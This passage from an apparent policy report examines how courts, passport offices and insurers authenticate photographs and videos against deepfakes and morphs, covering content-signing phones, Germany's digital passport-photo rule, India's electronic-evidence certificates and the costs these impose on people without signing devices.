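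Courts have some experience with this approach from another AI problem. After lawyers began submitting citations that AI had invented, Ontario changed its rules to require people to certify their citations and other material, according to Wilbur. Videos are harder to check, because a lawyer can quickly look up a case but has no comparable record of real events. A certificate that only affirms the lawyer's belief that a video is authentic would therefore be much less useful than one that lists the steps the lawyer took to check it.

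### The liar's dividend in court

People who oppose a heavy burden of proof on the party offering a recording worry most about the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain from public awareness that recordings can be faked. A guilty defendant can benefit from it without saying anything specific about the video in the case.

Judges can already stop some unfounded suggestions that evidence is fake. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message. The demonstration had no connection to the messages in that case and would only have made the jury doubt text messages in general. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York reversed a judgment for the defendant after defense counsel had told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".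 The note to draft Rule 901(c) cites both cases to show that judges can control such arguments without new powers.

Judges don't always use those powers. In *Amyda*, the defendant argued to the jury, without evidence, that the video was fake. The judge in *Martinez* told the defendant he could take his claims about AI-made wiretaps to the jury, a result that Capra called "less than ideal". But a defendant is entitled to say that the government hasn't proved its case, and "you have only their word for where this came from" can be a fair argument when it is true. A judge can allow that argument while stopping a lawyer from telling the jury, with no evidence, that the video is a deepfake.

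Canadian guidance is similar. Lee explains that the Canadian Judicial Council doesn't want judges to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, or to dismiss the claim without considering it. The Council refers to *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body camera footage.

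The reported cases are only weak evidence that the liar's dividend works in court. *Amyda*, *Medow*, *DeMissie* and *Martinez* all involved claims of fakery without good support, and none kept the recordings out. *M.S.* is the exception, if one agrees with the dissents. But an accusation can burden others even when it fails. In *DeMissie*, the casino, the police and the judge all had to respond to one man's belief about a jolt in a video. A poorer opponent might have settled. Written decisions also can't show how many jurors privately discounted a genuine recording. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's finding that people are too ready to reject real video suggests that some do.

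Santa Clara County judge Erica Yew, whom the committee's papers quote, fears that the burden of proof could shift in practice without anyone deciding that it should. A defendant facing a convincing fake may have to prove that something never happened. She also thinks that courts see more fabricated evidence than public reports suggest, and she knows of no central place where judges can record it. Creating such a record would take less work than writing a new evidence rule, and it would help the committee decide whether a new rule is needed. The record should include failed accusations as well as proven fakes, because the harm from placing the burden on either side depends on how common both are.

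### Decisions without a judge and jury

The committee's arguments depend on having lawyers, pretrial hearings and a judge who can keep evidence from a jury, but many decisions involve none of these. Kira Antell of the Justice Department told the committee about administrative law judges, who hear disputes over benefits such as those for disability and veterans. Many people who appear before them have no lawyer, and some may submit fake reports that they made with AI or Microsoft Word. The department was preparing a survey on what these judges encounter and whether it matters to them how a fake was made.

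A duty on lawyers has no effect in a hearing without lawyers. Requiring applicants to prove that every document is authentic would be hard on someone who has only a phone photograph of a doctor's letter. The agency is usually better placed to check in such a case, because it can ring the doctor's office. It makes sense for the agency to call before asking the applicant for more proof.

An insurer also allocates the burden of proof, often without realizing it. If a claims handler rejects the bumper photograph on a detector's score alone, the driver has to prove that the photograph is real. The insurer could instead follow the structure of draft Rule 901(c) without its legal procedures. The handler would have to give a specific reason for suspicion before the driver had to send the original file or let an engineer see the car.

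## What a requirement costs people without signing devices

If a court presumes that signed recordings are genuine, or an insurer refuses unsigned photographs, people who own a signing device gain an advantage over everyone else, and few people own one as of December 2026.

### Who can sign a recording today

Google's Pixel phones come closest to signing everything automatically. The Pixel 10, whose standard version cost $799 at launch, was the first Pixel with a camera app that attached Content Credentials to every photo, according to Lynch and Hanna's *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (2025). Google promised in May 2026 to add them to videos from the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 too, according to Jetstream's *Google Pixel 8, 9, and 10 to Add C2PA Content Credentials* (2026). TecStudio's *Pixel Camera 11.3 chega a celulares Pixel antigos com controles redesenhados* (2026) describes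 a camera update that was slowly reaching older Pixels in December. The updated app's settings now mention the credentials, which are always on.

Samsung's Galaxy S25, released in early 2025, attached credentials to pictures that the owner had edited with AI but not to ordinary photographs, according to PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025). PhoneArena reports that Samsung is bringing the same record of AI edits to older Galaxy phones. An honest Galaxy owner might therefore have credentials only for AI-edited pictures, which an insurer would trust least.

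Apple's Reference Image mode works only on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which start at $1,199 and $1,299 in the US. It takes photographs but not video, and the owner has to opt in. Apple did not offer it in China at launch, and iPhone owners in the EU could view reference images but not take them (Apple, 2026).

Dedicated cameras are not much better. In August 2025, *Google brings Content Credentials to phones for the first time* (2025) reported that some Leica cameras signed pictures as sold, that Nikon and Sony limited signing to news agencies, and that many cameras needed a separate upgrade. Nikon then suspended its service.

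Apple and Google don't publish sales by model, so the share of phones that can sign is hard to estimate. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* says roughly 1.5 billion iPhones are in use. If Apple had sold 45 million iPhone 18 Pros by December, they would make up 3% of that total, and Google sells far fewer phones. Signing phones are therefore probably no more than a few percent of phones in use, and many iPhone 18 Pro owners will never turn on Reference mode.

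A California law, AB 853, should raise that share. It added *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3*, which applies to recording devices first produced for sale in the state on or after January 1, 2028. By default, these devices must add hidden data giving the maker's name, the device's name and version number, and the date and time. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the law exempts companies that only assemble such devices.

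The new data won't always be good enough for an insurer. The duty applies only where it is technically feasible and fits widely adopted standards. The section doesn't mention secure hardware or require anyone to update a phone made before 2028.

### Genuine recordings that a strict rule would exclude

A tenant photographs black mold above her child's bed with a six-year-old phone, and her landlord says the picture is AI-generated. If the housing court accepted only signed photographs, she might have to spend close to a month's rent on a new iPhone. She could retake the picture because the mold is still there, but a woman whose partner hit her last spring can't photograph the bruises again. Her partner may also read her messages, pay for her phone or smash it. Much of her evidence may be voicemails and screenshots of threats, which a camera's signature doesn't cover.

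A bystander who sees police beating someone has to film it with whatever phone he is carrying. If it is an iPhone 18 Pro, Reference mode won't sign the video. If it is a Pixel 10 Pro and he takes photographs from the far end of the street at 30x to 100x zoom, Android Authority reports that they get the label "Edited with AI tools", because the phone uses generative AI to produce them. A court should be careful with detail that AI may have invented, such as an object in somebody's hand. But a rule that excluded every picture with that label would also exclude reliable information, such as how many officers were there.

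The family of a man injured at work may have only a clip that a colleague sent them through a messaging app before moving abroad. Even if the colleague's phone signed the clip, the app may well have removed the signature. The family did nothing wrong, but they can't recover the original. Indian courts already see this problem with parties who lack the original device.

A witness in a conflict zone may have no internet connection for days. Apple's phone gets its time tokens online, so after ten days offline it could show only that the witness took the picture sometime in those ten days. The witness would also have to reconnect before uploading the negative to Apple for developing. Google's Pixel 10 suits this witness better because it has a protected clock and can sign its own timestamps offline. But the clock keeps trusted time only while the phone stays on, and the witness may have nowhere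 to charge it.

WITNESS, an organization that helps people use video to defend human rights, raised several of these problems in its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, before C2PA existed. The report warned that authentication systems could leave out people with older hardware, and that phones whose owners had removed the built-in restrictions would be unable to produce verifiable recordings. Google's system has the second limitation. Before issuing a certificate, Google checks whether the phone started up in an approved version of Android and how recently it received security updates. These checks make forgery harder, but they can exclude people who install a different operating system for privacy, and perhaps people whose phones no longer receive updates.

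### When only one side has signatures

Police forces can buy body cameras that sign every file, and supermarkets can buy security cameras that do the same. The people who complain about these institutions mostly have ordinary phones. If police and bystanders each had 100 genuine recordings across a series of cases, and every police recording was signed but only 3 of the bystanders' were, a rule requiring signatures would exclude 97 genuine recordings, all from bystanders.

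Even a milder rule can be unfair if the court treats a missing signature as equally suspicious on both sides, because a missing signature is strong evidence only against someone whose equipment nearly always signs. In a hypothetical case, fakes never have signatures and 1% of the recordings from each side are fake. If police cameras sign 99% of genuine files, about half of the unsigned police files are fake, so the court has good reason to ask what happened. If bystanders' phones sign 3% of genuine files, only about 1.03% of the unsigned bystander files are fake, hardly more than the 1% among all bystander files.

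A signed police or company recording can also mislead a court by leaving out relevant events. Suppose a customer slips in a supermarket, and the supermarket submits two minutes of signed footage that shows a dry floor. The footage may be genuine, but the supermarket chose which part to submit, and the spill could have been visible ten minutes earlier. Similarly, a signed police video doesn't show what happened before the officer turned on the camera.

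The customer can benefit from the supermarket's signatures too, if she can get the whole recording. Signing makes it harder for someone at the supermarket to alter a file unnoticed, and she could rely on the signature if the footage supports her. A court that gives signed footage special treatment should therefore require its owner to keep the footage from the surrounding hours and hand it over, along with the system's logs. The defendant in *United States v. Martinez*, whom the judge did not allow to inspect the wiretap equipment, would have needed something similar.

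A court could also require signatures only from parties that can reasonably provide them. Police forces and large companies choose their equipment in advance, so a court can expect them to sign their recordings or explain why they haven't. It would be unreasonable to expect the same of a tenant.

### What a signature can reveal

The danger to an anonymous source depends on what the device signs and whose key it uses. Sony's system records the camera's serial number, the time and the GPS position, according to Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication*. A news agency may want all of this to protect its photographer's work. But if a factory worker photographs a chemical leak, the employer could find out who bought the camera from the serial number alone.

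Apple criticizes systems based on C2PA for this reason, arguing that they can tie a picture to a particular device or person and endanger photographers. C2PA doesn't require such a link, and Google's Pixel 10 avoids it by using each key and certificate for only one picture. If a phone signed every picture with the same key, anyone could compare the signatures and match a photograph the worker posted under her own name with the one she sent anonymously.

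Google also has to issue the certificates without learning who gets them. Its servers check that a genuine phone is running the genuine camera app, but they don't require the user to log in. Lynch and Hanna say that a strict policy forbids logging IP addresses or similar information that could connect a certificate to a user. A recipient who opens the picture's details sees which company signed the information. Google's examples for an ordinary Pixel photograph are "Info by Google LLC" and "Media captured with a camera".

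Apple hides which phone took a picture by signing the finished picture with its own key. But it also wants to be able to revoke all pictures from a compromised sensor, so it has to record which sensor took each picture. Schneier (2026), a security expert, quotes Apple's explanation in *Apple's Verified Photography System*. Apple keeps the record private, and people check pictures against a list on their own device, so they don't reveal which picture they are checking.

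Apple's private record could still endanger a source if a government forced the company to hand it over. One of Schneier's readers suggested that somebody could also compromise a journalist's phone so that Apple would cancel all the pictures from it. Both risks are speculative, but a human rights group would want to know who can demand the record and how a photographer can appeal a cancellation.

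Sending the file too early is an easier mistake to make. Another reader quotes Apple's support page, which warns that until Apple has developed a picture taken in Reference mode, the file may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, even if the photographer zoomed in. A source who sent the undeveloped picture to a newspaper could identify her phone and expose the colleague standing next to the leak.

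Removing these details doesn't make a source anonymous. A one-time certificate can't hide what the picture shows. If the worker took it from the only window overlooking the tank, her employer can work out where she stood. Faint sensor noise may link the picture to others from the same phone, and the account she used to send it may have her name on it. The device's name could also help an employer identify her if only one person on the site has that model. Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* says that AB 853 requires large platforms to show that name where available.

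A newsroom can reduce the danger by checking the signed original, storing it securely and publishing a copy without identifying metadata under its own name. Readers then have to trust the newsroom. This doesn't work as well in court, where the other side may demand the original and ask who took it. A pseudonymous certificate can show that a genuine phone took the picture, but it leaves the other side with no witness to cross-examine about what happened outside the frame.

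### How supporters of a requirement reply

Supporters of a requirement can answer that fakes also hurt people with little power. A landlord could fabricate a photograph of a wrecked kitchen to keep a deposit, and an abusive partner could clone a woman's voice to make her sound threatening. The tenant and the woman may be unable to pay an expert to expose the fake, so they could gain the most from a rule that excludes it.

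This is a good argument for protecting them, but not for requiring them to sign their own recordings. In *United States v. Hernandez*, false recordings from a government informant led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors could have asked that informant to use a signing device without asking the same of every crime victim. In a dispute between two private people the choice is harder, because the tenant's old phone and the abusive partner's old phone both produce unsigned files. A rule that excluded unsigned files would protect her from his fake but also exclude her genuine recording.

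Supporters also point out that people can sign pictures without buying a new phone. SignedShot is a free iPhone app that signs each picture with a key in the phone's secure hardware. True Capture's *TrueCapture*, another free app, works on any iPhone with iOS 16, including the iPhone 8 from 2017. The tenant could install either one and photograph the mold that evening.

These apps are useful when the damage is still there to photograph, but they can't sign a picture that somebody has already taken. A bystander would have to install one before needing it and remember to open it instead of the normal camera. SignedShot also stores its proof in a separate file, which people can lose when they forward the picture. True Capture's developer says the app may collect location and contact details but doesn't link them to the user's identity.

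An institution might still reject the apps' signatures. Lynch and Hanna wrote in September 2025 that a mobile app could reach the highest security level in C2PA's certification program only on Android. An insurer that required that level would have excluded every iPhone app, even those with sound cryptography. An institution that recommends an app should therefore test it first and promise to accept its pictures.

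The third reply is that coverage will grow as people replace their phones. Google's promise to bring video signing to the Pixel 8 suggests that some owners won't need a new phone. But although PhotoWorkout expected all 1.5 billion iPhones to gain Apple's feature, only the iPhone 18 Pro models did, because it needs a new sensor.

If every new phone could sign from the start of 2028 and everyone bought a new one every four years, all phones could sign by the end of 2031. But people don't replace phones that regularly. If a random quarter of phones were replaced each year, about 68% could sign after four years and 90% after eight. The actual share would probably rise more slowly, because California's law doesn't cover older models still on sale or phones sold only elsewhere.

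Someone who buys three-year-old phones second-hand gets every new feature at least three years late, so poor people would tend to be among the last to get a phone that can sign. As these phones spread, a strict rule would exclude fewer people, but a larger share of those excluded would be poor. Institutions might also have less patience with them because everybody else can sign.

### Fallback routes

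Each fallback route asks something different of the person who can't sign, so an institution should offer several.

The cheapest alternative to a signing device is usually a sworn statement. A tenant who submits a photograph, for example, writes down when she took it, what it shows and what has happened to the file since, and accepts that she can be punished for lying. US federal law generally lets people make such a statement without a notary. She may still need help if she can't write easily in the court's language, and an abused woman needs a way to keep her address out of a statement that her partner will read. People can also lie in a sworn statement, so an institution should ask for details it can check, such as "I took this at about seven, just after my sister phoned", rather than just "this photograph is authentic".

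Inspecting a device can provide stronger evidence, but it places a greater burden on the owner. She may have to give up her phone for hours or days, which she may need for work or to call for help. The examiner could also see her medical messages, or the names of people who have nothing to do with the dispute. An institution can limit both problems by having a neutral examiner copy only the disputed file, the files around it and the relevant system records while she waits. It should also pay for any inspection it asks for. The injured man's family can't offer the phone that filmed the accident, but they can show the message thread and help the examiner contact the colleague.

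An in-person visit works when there is still something to see. The housing court could send an inspector to look at the mold, and an insurer could send an engineer to the car. If people have to come to an office instead, an hourly worker may lose half a day's wages, and a disabled person may not be able to get there. A live video call is cheaper. The inspector can ask the tenant to walk in from the street, show the house number and scrape the wall, which would be hard to fake on demand, though not impossible.

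If a problem keeps happening, the institution can lend the person a signing device, though the device can't record anything that happened before the loan. A council could give the tenant a camera for a week to record water coming through the ceiling, or a sealed sound recorder if the complaint is about noise. She has to be at home to receive the device, learn how to use it and return it. A loaned camera is much riskier for a woman whose violent partner might find it, and a witness in a conflict zone could be arrested at a checkpoint for carrying one.

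Another person can corroborate evidence without a signing device. A nurse who saw the bruises can confirm the injuries, and a second bystander may have filmed the same arrest from across the street. If the two bystanders don't know each other and their videos show events in the same order, a forger would have had to fake both. But witnesses may fear the police or a landlord, and abuse often happens where nobody else can see. An institution should therefore never make a second witness compulsory.

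Fraudsters can use these routes too, so staff have to ask probing questions. Staff can still start with the least demanding route and move to another only if a specific doubt remains. The tenant could first give a short statement, then join a video call, and have a visit only if the landlord gives a reason to think she staged the call. The institution should describe these options in the same letter that asks for a signed photograph, because a tenant who reads only "signed images required" may never send the picture.

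## What happened where authentication became compulsory

Passport offices, courts and email companies already refuse some records that arrive without authentication. People can compare what happened before and after each requirement took effect, but this is often difficult because few institutions had counted the fakes beforehand. It is usually easier to find out who paid for the change and who had trouble complying.

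### Passport photographs in Germany

Until 2025, applicants for a German passport could hand over a printed photograph from almost anywhere. This allowed them to submit a morphed portrait, in which software has blended two people's faces. Two women of similar age and appearance could make such a portrait, and one of them could apply with it. If it looked enough like her to satisfy the clerk, the office would issue a genuine passport that either woman could use.

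Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that a morph, a photograph that combines two faces, can fool face recognition software as well as border guards because it resembles both people closely enough to match either. According to Biometric Update's *Germany to mandate biometric photos for documents*, the German Federal Police found the first case in 2013, when somebody presented a British passport with a morphed photograph. Officials have caught other morphs through ordinary border and immigration checks, but Ngan and Grother say nobody knows how common they are.

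The German government wrote in its 2020 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Sicherheit im Pass-, Ausweis- und ausländerrechtlichen Dokumentenwesen*, that no reliable check for morphed photographs existed, and that printing and rescanning a picture made checking even harder. Applicants brought prints, which were about the worst form of photograph for a detector.

Since May 1, 2025, the photograph has had to reach the office digitally. The rule also covers identity cards and residence permits. The applicant can have the photograph taken at the office, often at a PointID terminal from the Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints the passports. Or a registered photographer can upload it to an encrypted cloud service and give the applicant a printed code, which the clerk scans to retrieve the picture. BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, sets the technical requirements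 for this transfer.

### What morph detectors can do now

Detectors have improved since the government wrote its bill. NIST reported in August 2025 that the best detectors working from a single photograph could catch up to 100% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%, if their developers had trained them on the software that made the morphs. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate could fall well below 40%. Detectors of AI-generated images have the same weakness with new generators.

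Other detectors compare the suspicious photograph with one known to be genuine. They caught between 72% and 90% of morphs in the best cases, and their results varied less with the software. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports a 2026 talk in which Mei Ngan, who works on NIST's tests, described a leading detector of this type that caught about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photograph in a hundred. Ngan considered the best systems very close to being useful, and suggested running them in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterward.

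The German bill assumed that offices would issue about 57 million documents in five years, or 11.4 million a year. At that volume, a detector that wrongly flagged one honest applicant in a hundred would flag around 114,000 of them annually. If one photograph in 100,000 were a morph (an invented figure), there would be 114 morphs a year and the detector would catch about 82. Staff would have to clear nearly 1,400 honest people for every morph they found. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the agency's running comparison of detectors, uses a stricter false alarm rate of three in a thousand, which would still mean about 34,000 false alarms a year.

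The second photograph is also hard to get when someone first applies. The office could take one itself, but then it could put that picture in the passport instead of the one the applicant brought. Two-photograph detectors make more sense at a border gate, where a camera films the traveler anyway, or at a renewal, if the office has an old picture it trusts. Ngan and Grother call keeping morphs out one of the most effective defenses, and recommend detection for agencies that can't control how people take their photographs.

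### Who paid for the German rule

An applicant who uses the office's terminal pays 6 euros. Photo studios usually charge 10 to 30 euros, according to the Green members of parliament whose questions appear in the Bundesregierung's *Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen und dem PointID-System* (2026). The terminal saves money for people who would have gone to a studio, but those who used to take their own pictures at home now pay at least 6 euros more.

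The 2020 bill estimated that equipping nearly every office with about 9,500 terminals would cost 171 million euros over five years. The fee would cover this exactly if, as the bill assumed, half of the 57 million documents used a photograph taken at the office. In *Umstellung auf digitale Lichtbilder in Pass- und Ausweisdokumenten* (2025), an early notice to municipalities, the interior ministry (BMI) still planned to send 3.95 euros of each fee to the Bundesdruckerei.

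By June 2026, the German government described the 6 euros as payment for the offices' own work, unconnected to the Bundesdruckerei's costs. The price of an identity card, which rose from 37 to 46 euros in February 2026, includes 7.46 euros for infrastructure such as equipment for recording biometric data. People who pay a photographer therefore seem to help pay for the terminals too. In response to this complaint, the government says that everyone uses the offices' fingerprint scanners and that small towns often have no photographer within reasonable distance.

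heise online's *E-Passport Transfer to offer photo studios secure transfer of passport photos* describes a service that charges studios 0.75 euros for each picture they send. DIHK, which represents Germany's chambers of commerce, says private providers have invested heavily and now face a state-owned competitor. DIHK is speaking for its members, but the complaint is understandable because the 6-euro fee is the same nationwide and the government says private studios' prices may not be considered in setting it.

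### Late terminals and missing pictures

The rule took effect before the equipment was ready. The interior ministry had planned for every municipality to have a terminal by May 1, but warned that deliveries would continue into the summer. The City of Wiesbaden announced in *Temporary additional paper photo required for ID documents* that its offices could not retrieve any digital photographs because of a fault in the connection to the photographers' services. Its terminals hadn't arrived either. The city urged people to bring a paper photograph as well as the digital one, so some residents had to get both.

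They could do this because the government accepted paper photographs until July 31, 2025. Without that three-month grace period, Wiesbaden might have had to turn away people with urgent travel plans over a fault they had not caused. Some exceptions lasted longer. In July, the Berlin Immigration Office told applicants for certain documents to keep bringing pictures on photographic paper (*Digitale Fotos für Aufenthaltsdokumente*, 2025).

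The terminals' hardware suits people between 1.20 and 2.10 meters tall. Some municipalities therefore sent children under six to a photographer, so their parents couldn't use the cheaper option. The government replied that staff or parents can help smaller children, that the Bundesdruckerei has since improved the system for babies, and that anyone can now use it. The government has no figures on how many people went elsewhere because the terminal didn't work for them.

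heise online's *Passport photos* reports that security researchers also criticized private providers for temporarily storing the pictures with Amazon's cloud service. The government says the pictures are encrypted all the way from the photographer to the office, and that the provider must delete them within six months. This may be adequate protection, but applicants who used to hand a print directly to a clerk now have to trust at least one more company.

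About 4,950 of Germany's roughly 6,500 office sites had a PointID terminal by June 2026. Each municipality decides whether to offer photography and what to do if the only local photographer falls ill or closes. The interior ministry recommended keeping equipment for emergencies or making an arrangement with a neighboring town, but didn't require either. If the photographer is unavailable, people in a village without a terminal therefore depend on how well their local council has planned.

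### Whether the German rule stopped morphing

The official figures do not show whether morphing has declined. When the Green members asked how many morphs the authorities had found since 2020, the government said it had no data. The police count suspected photograph manipulation together with many other kinds of document forgery, for a total of 87,652 cases in 2024 and 87,969 in 2025. That total would probably have been much the same even if morphing had disappeared. Because passports can last ten years, a morph that got through in April 2025 may remain usable until 2035.

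A dishonest photographer could still upload a morph, and encryption would deliver it intact to the clerk. The government considered allowing only photographs taken at the office, which it thought would be most secure, but rejected the idea because of the economic effect on photographers. About 40% of the photographs that offices now process come from the cloud services. Ngan and Grother accept certified photographers as a way to spare people long journeys, but say the photographers should be trained and vetted and should send their pictures straight to the agency.

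Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* argues that digital photographs alone won't end morphing. The institute develops morph detectors, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The argument is reasonable for photos supplied by photographers, where a detector would at least receive the original digital file instead of a scanned print. It is much weaker for photos the office takes of the applicant in person.

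### India's certificate for electronic evidence

India has required authentication for much longer, through a signed statement rather than a special camera. Parliament added section 65B to the Indian Evidence Act in 2000 to deal with copies of computer records, long before deepfakes, so the rule was not a response to failed detectors. Anyone who offers a printout, disc or other copy must supply a certificate that identifies the record, describes how a computer produced it and gives details of the device. Someone officially responsible for the device, or for the activity it recorded, must sign the certificate.

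The conditions concern routine office computing. The computer must have been in regular use and working properly, and someone must have regularly entered that kind of information into it. The person signing can state these things to the best of their knowledge and belief, so they could truthfully certify a hard drive full of deepfakes. The certificate requirement also differs from the legal presumptions that EU law attaches to qualified electronic timestamps and Chinese rules attach to blockchain records, because an Indian court might never consider a copy without a certificate.

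For years, courts didn't insist on a certificate. India's Supreme Court decided in 2005 that parties could prove electronic records in other ways. It reversed this in September 2014 in *Anvar P.V. v. P.K. Basheer*, an election dispute in which the losing candidate relied on CDs of campaign songs and announcements. The court held that he could not use the CDs because he had no certificate for them.

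Madhya Pradesh High Court (2017) quotes the judges in *Anvar*, who said the case would have been different if the candidate had produced the original CDs from the campaign, perhaps after the police had seized them. The Centre for Internet and Society (2014) expected the decision to also change how prosecutors presented wiretap recordings. Those recordings usually reach court as copies, and the telephone company or agency that made them has to provide the certificate.

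The new rule also threatened old cases, because trial lawyers had relied on the 2005 decision and hadn't asked for certificates. The Supreme Court of India warned in 2017 that applying *Anvar* to the past could unsettle cases that courts had already decided. Any strict authentication rule will have a similar problem if it applies to records that predate it.

### People who could not get a certificate

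Suppose a shop's camera films a robbery and the victim gets a copy from an employee. She doesn't control the camera system, and the owner may refuse to sign a certificate. In *Shafhi Mohammad v. State of Himachal Pradesh* (2018), two Supreme Court judges held that a party without the device did not have to produce a certificate, and that judges could relax the requirement in the interest of justice. But three judges had decided *Anvar*, and a bench of two could not overrule them, so lower courts had two conflicting decisions.

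The case that settled the conflict shows how a certificate requirement can protect the wrong person. *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v. Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal and Ors* (Justice Nariman, 2020) concerned a state election in Jalna, Maharashtra, which Khotkar won by 296 votes. His defeated opponent said that officials had accepted Khotkar's nomination papers after the 3 p.m. deadline. The officials' cameras had filmed the office that day, and the challengers said the video showed him presenting the papers at 3:53.

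The Bombay High Court ordered the Election Commission to produce the original recordings with the necessary certificates. Only officials whom the video might embarrass could authenticate it. They sent discs with a note confirming only that these were the discs in their files. The defeated candidate kept asking for a proper certificate, and officials first replied that they couldn't provide one while the case was in progress. The High Court concluded that they had "intentionally avoided" giving it.

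The official in charge of the election had testified that her office regularly used the cameras and that nobody had complained about how they worked. The High Court treated her sworn answers as "substantial compliance" with the certificate requirement, watched the discs and declared the election void. Cross-examination had arguably given the judges better evidence than a certificate would have.

The Supreme Court rejected that solution in July 2020. Legal Wires' *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar case* (2020) reports that the court upheld *Anvar* and overruled *Shafhi Mohammad*, so testimony could no longer replace the certificate. But Nishith Desai Associates' *Supreme Court* (2020), a law firm summary, notes that a party can seek the certificate at any stage, including during the trial, and can ask the court to order whoever controls the device to supply it.

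The court also excused people in the challengers' position from providing a certificate, because they had done everything possible to get one from officials they didn't control. The election result stayed void, since other evidence supported that finding. The victim of the shop robbery can now seek the same exemption, but she needs to know about it, apply to a judge and show that she tried to get a certificate. A person without a lawyer could easily give up after the shopkeeper's first refusal.

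The court confirmed in *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v. Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal and Ors* that the original doesn't need a certificate. Someone who filmed an event can bring the phone to court and testify about it, but this doesn't help a person who no longer has the phone or who received the video through a messaging app.

### Genuine evidence that courts excluded

The Jalna video is good evidence that the rule can keep out genuine material. It came from the state's own cameras, and the official responsible for them accepted under oath that they were in regular use. The dispute in the Supreme Court was about the missing paperwork. If the challengers had been less persistent, or had lacked other evidence, a technically reliable recording might have been excluded.

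The same omission can affect the outcome of criminal cases. In *Ravinder Singh v. State of Punjab* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to consider phone records because the prosecution had no certificate, not because it thought they had been faked. The court acquitted the defendant, who had been convicted of murdering two children. The other evidence against him was also weak, so the missing certificate was not the only reason for the acquittal.

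Such judgments can't show how often this happens, because they leave out cases in which a lawyer decided not to offer a recording and cases in which the police obtained a certificate routinely. Project 39A's *Section 65B(4) Evidence Act*, a critique from an Indian criminal justice program, argues that the law remained uncertain even after the 2020 decision. There is also no count of the fakes that the requirement kept out, so its benefits are as hard to measure as its harms.

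### The 2023 act and its hash values

India replaced the old evidence law with the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, which took effect on July 1, 2024. Section 63 keeps the certificate and adds a standard two-part form. The person in charge of the device, or of the activity it recorded, completes one part and an expert the other. Both state the record's hash, so a judge can check whether the file in court is the one they certified.

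This fixes a gap in the old certificate, which could describe a computer correctly without tying the description to one exact file. But the form allows MD5 and SHA-1 as well as SHA-256. Researchers can make two different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest party could prepare such a pair, certify one file and show the court the other. Courts would do better to accept only SHA-256 or something equally strong.

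The new certificate is harder to get because an expert must sign it. A police force can have its own staff sign, but a tenant with a recording of her landlord has to find an expert and may have to pay one. The act also requires the certificate to accompany the record each time a party submits it for admission. A strict reading of this requirement could leave less room for a late certificate than the 2020 judgment did.

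### Reading the chip in a passport

Banks and government agencies have had a related problem when people open accounts online. They usually asked a customer to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. Software then compared the faces and looked for signs of forgery in the photo of the document, which might be blurred or badly lit. Somebody with editing software could change the name or portrait before sending the photo. Ngan and Grother add that a fraudster can put a morph on a fake document to pass the face comparison.

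Most modern passports contain a chip that avoids much of this. The customer holds the passport against a phone, and the app reads the portrait and personal details along with a signed list of their hashes. The app checks these with the issuing country's certificate, much as an insurer's software checks a signed photograph, so an altered portrait fails. Many chips also hold a secret key that never leaves them and can prove they have it, so the app can detect data copied to another chip. A digital driving license on a phone works similarly.

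NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, completed in 2025, recognize this kind of digital evidence for US federal agencies and the services they use, but applicants can still use a physical document. The guidelines also provide for trusted referees, who are staff trained to help people who can't meet the normal requirements. This is sensible because many people have no passport, or have a phone that can't read one.

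The chip contains whatever the issuing country signed, including any mistake. If the two women in the earlier example got a morph into a German passport, the chip would contain their blended portrait with a valid signature, and a bank's app would accept it from either of them. Reading chips therefore makes it even more important to control the photograph when somebody applies. Border officers can also compare fingerprints, which Ngan and Grother consider harder to manipulate because officials often collect them in person. But a private company normally can't read fingerprints from the chip.

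A thief with a stolen passport still has to pass the selfie check, and may do so with an injection attack, which feeds the app a prepared video in place of the camera's picture. Shanghai prosecutors described such a case in 2021. Two people bought photographs and personal data, animated the faces, and used altered phones to pass a tax system's face check. The agency controlled the app and asked for live capture, but did not control the phones. The pair then issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan.

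In its guidelines, NIST now tells identity services to guard against injected and forged media, partly by checking for signs that the video comes from a real camera. These services therefore need detection even with a signed chip. Ngan and Grother suggest sending suspicious applicants to a staffed office, but warn that this assumes people can reach one. Most figures on the growth of injection attacks come from companies that sell defenses against them, and are often percentage increases, which can be very large if the attacks were rare to begin with.

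### Photographs taken in an insurer's app

Some insurers now send claimants a link to an app that takes the photographs itself. Suppose an insurer introduces this for damaged bumpers and later finds that 8% of claimants never finish, compared with 3% when they could upload any picture. Some of the additional dropouts may well be fraudsters who gave up, but others may have an old phone, poor eyesight or a car that the garage has already repaired. A company selling the app might nevertheless count them all as fraud prevented.

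Published fraud totals, such as Admiral's, don't separate these groups, so they can't show the effect of controlled photographs. An insurer could measure that effect by randomly assigning claims to the app or to ordinary uploads and having investigators check a sample from both groups, including people who dropped out. It should also count complaints and delayed payments. Without such a test, vendors' figures are a poor basis for refusing every photograph taken outside an app.

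### Authenticated email in 2024

Email is a larger precedent with better data, though the data measure compliance, not fraud. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their email. Google applied this to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Senders must list the servers allowed to send their mail, sign each message with a key that belongs to their domain, and publish a policy for handling messages that fail the checks. The domain shown in the sender's address must also match an authenticated one.

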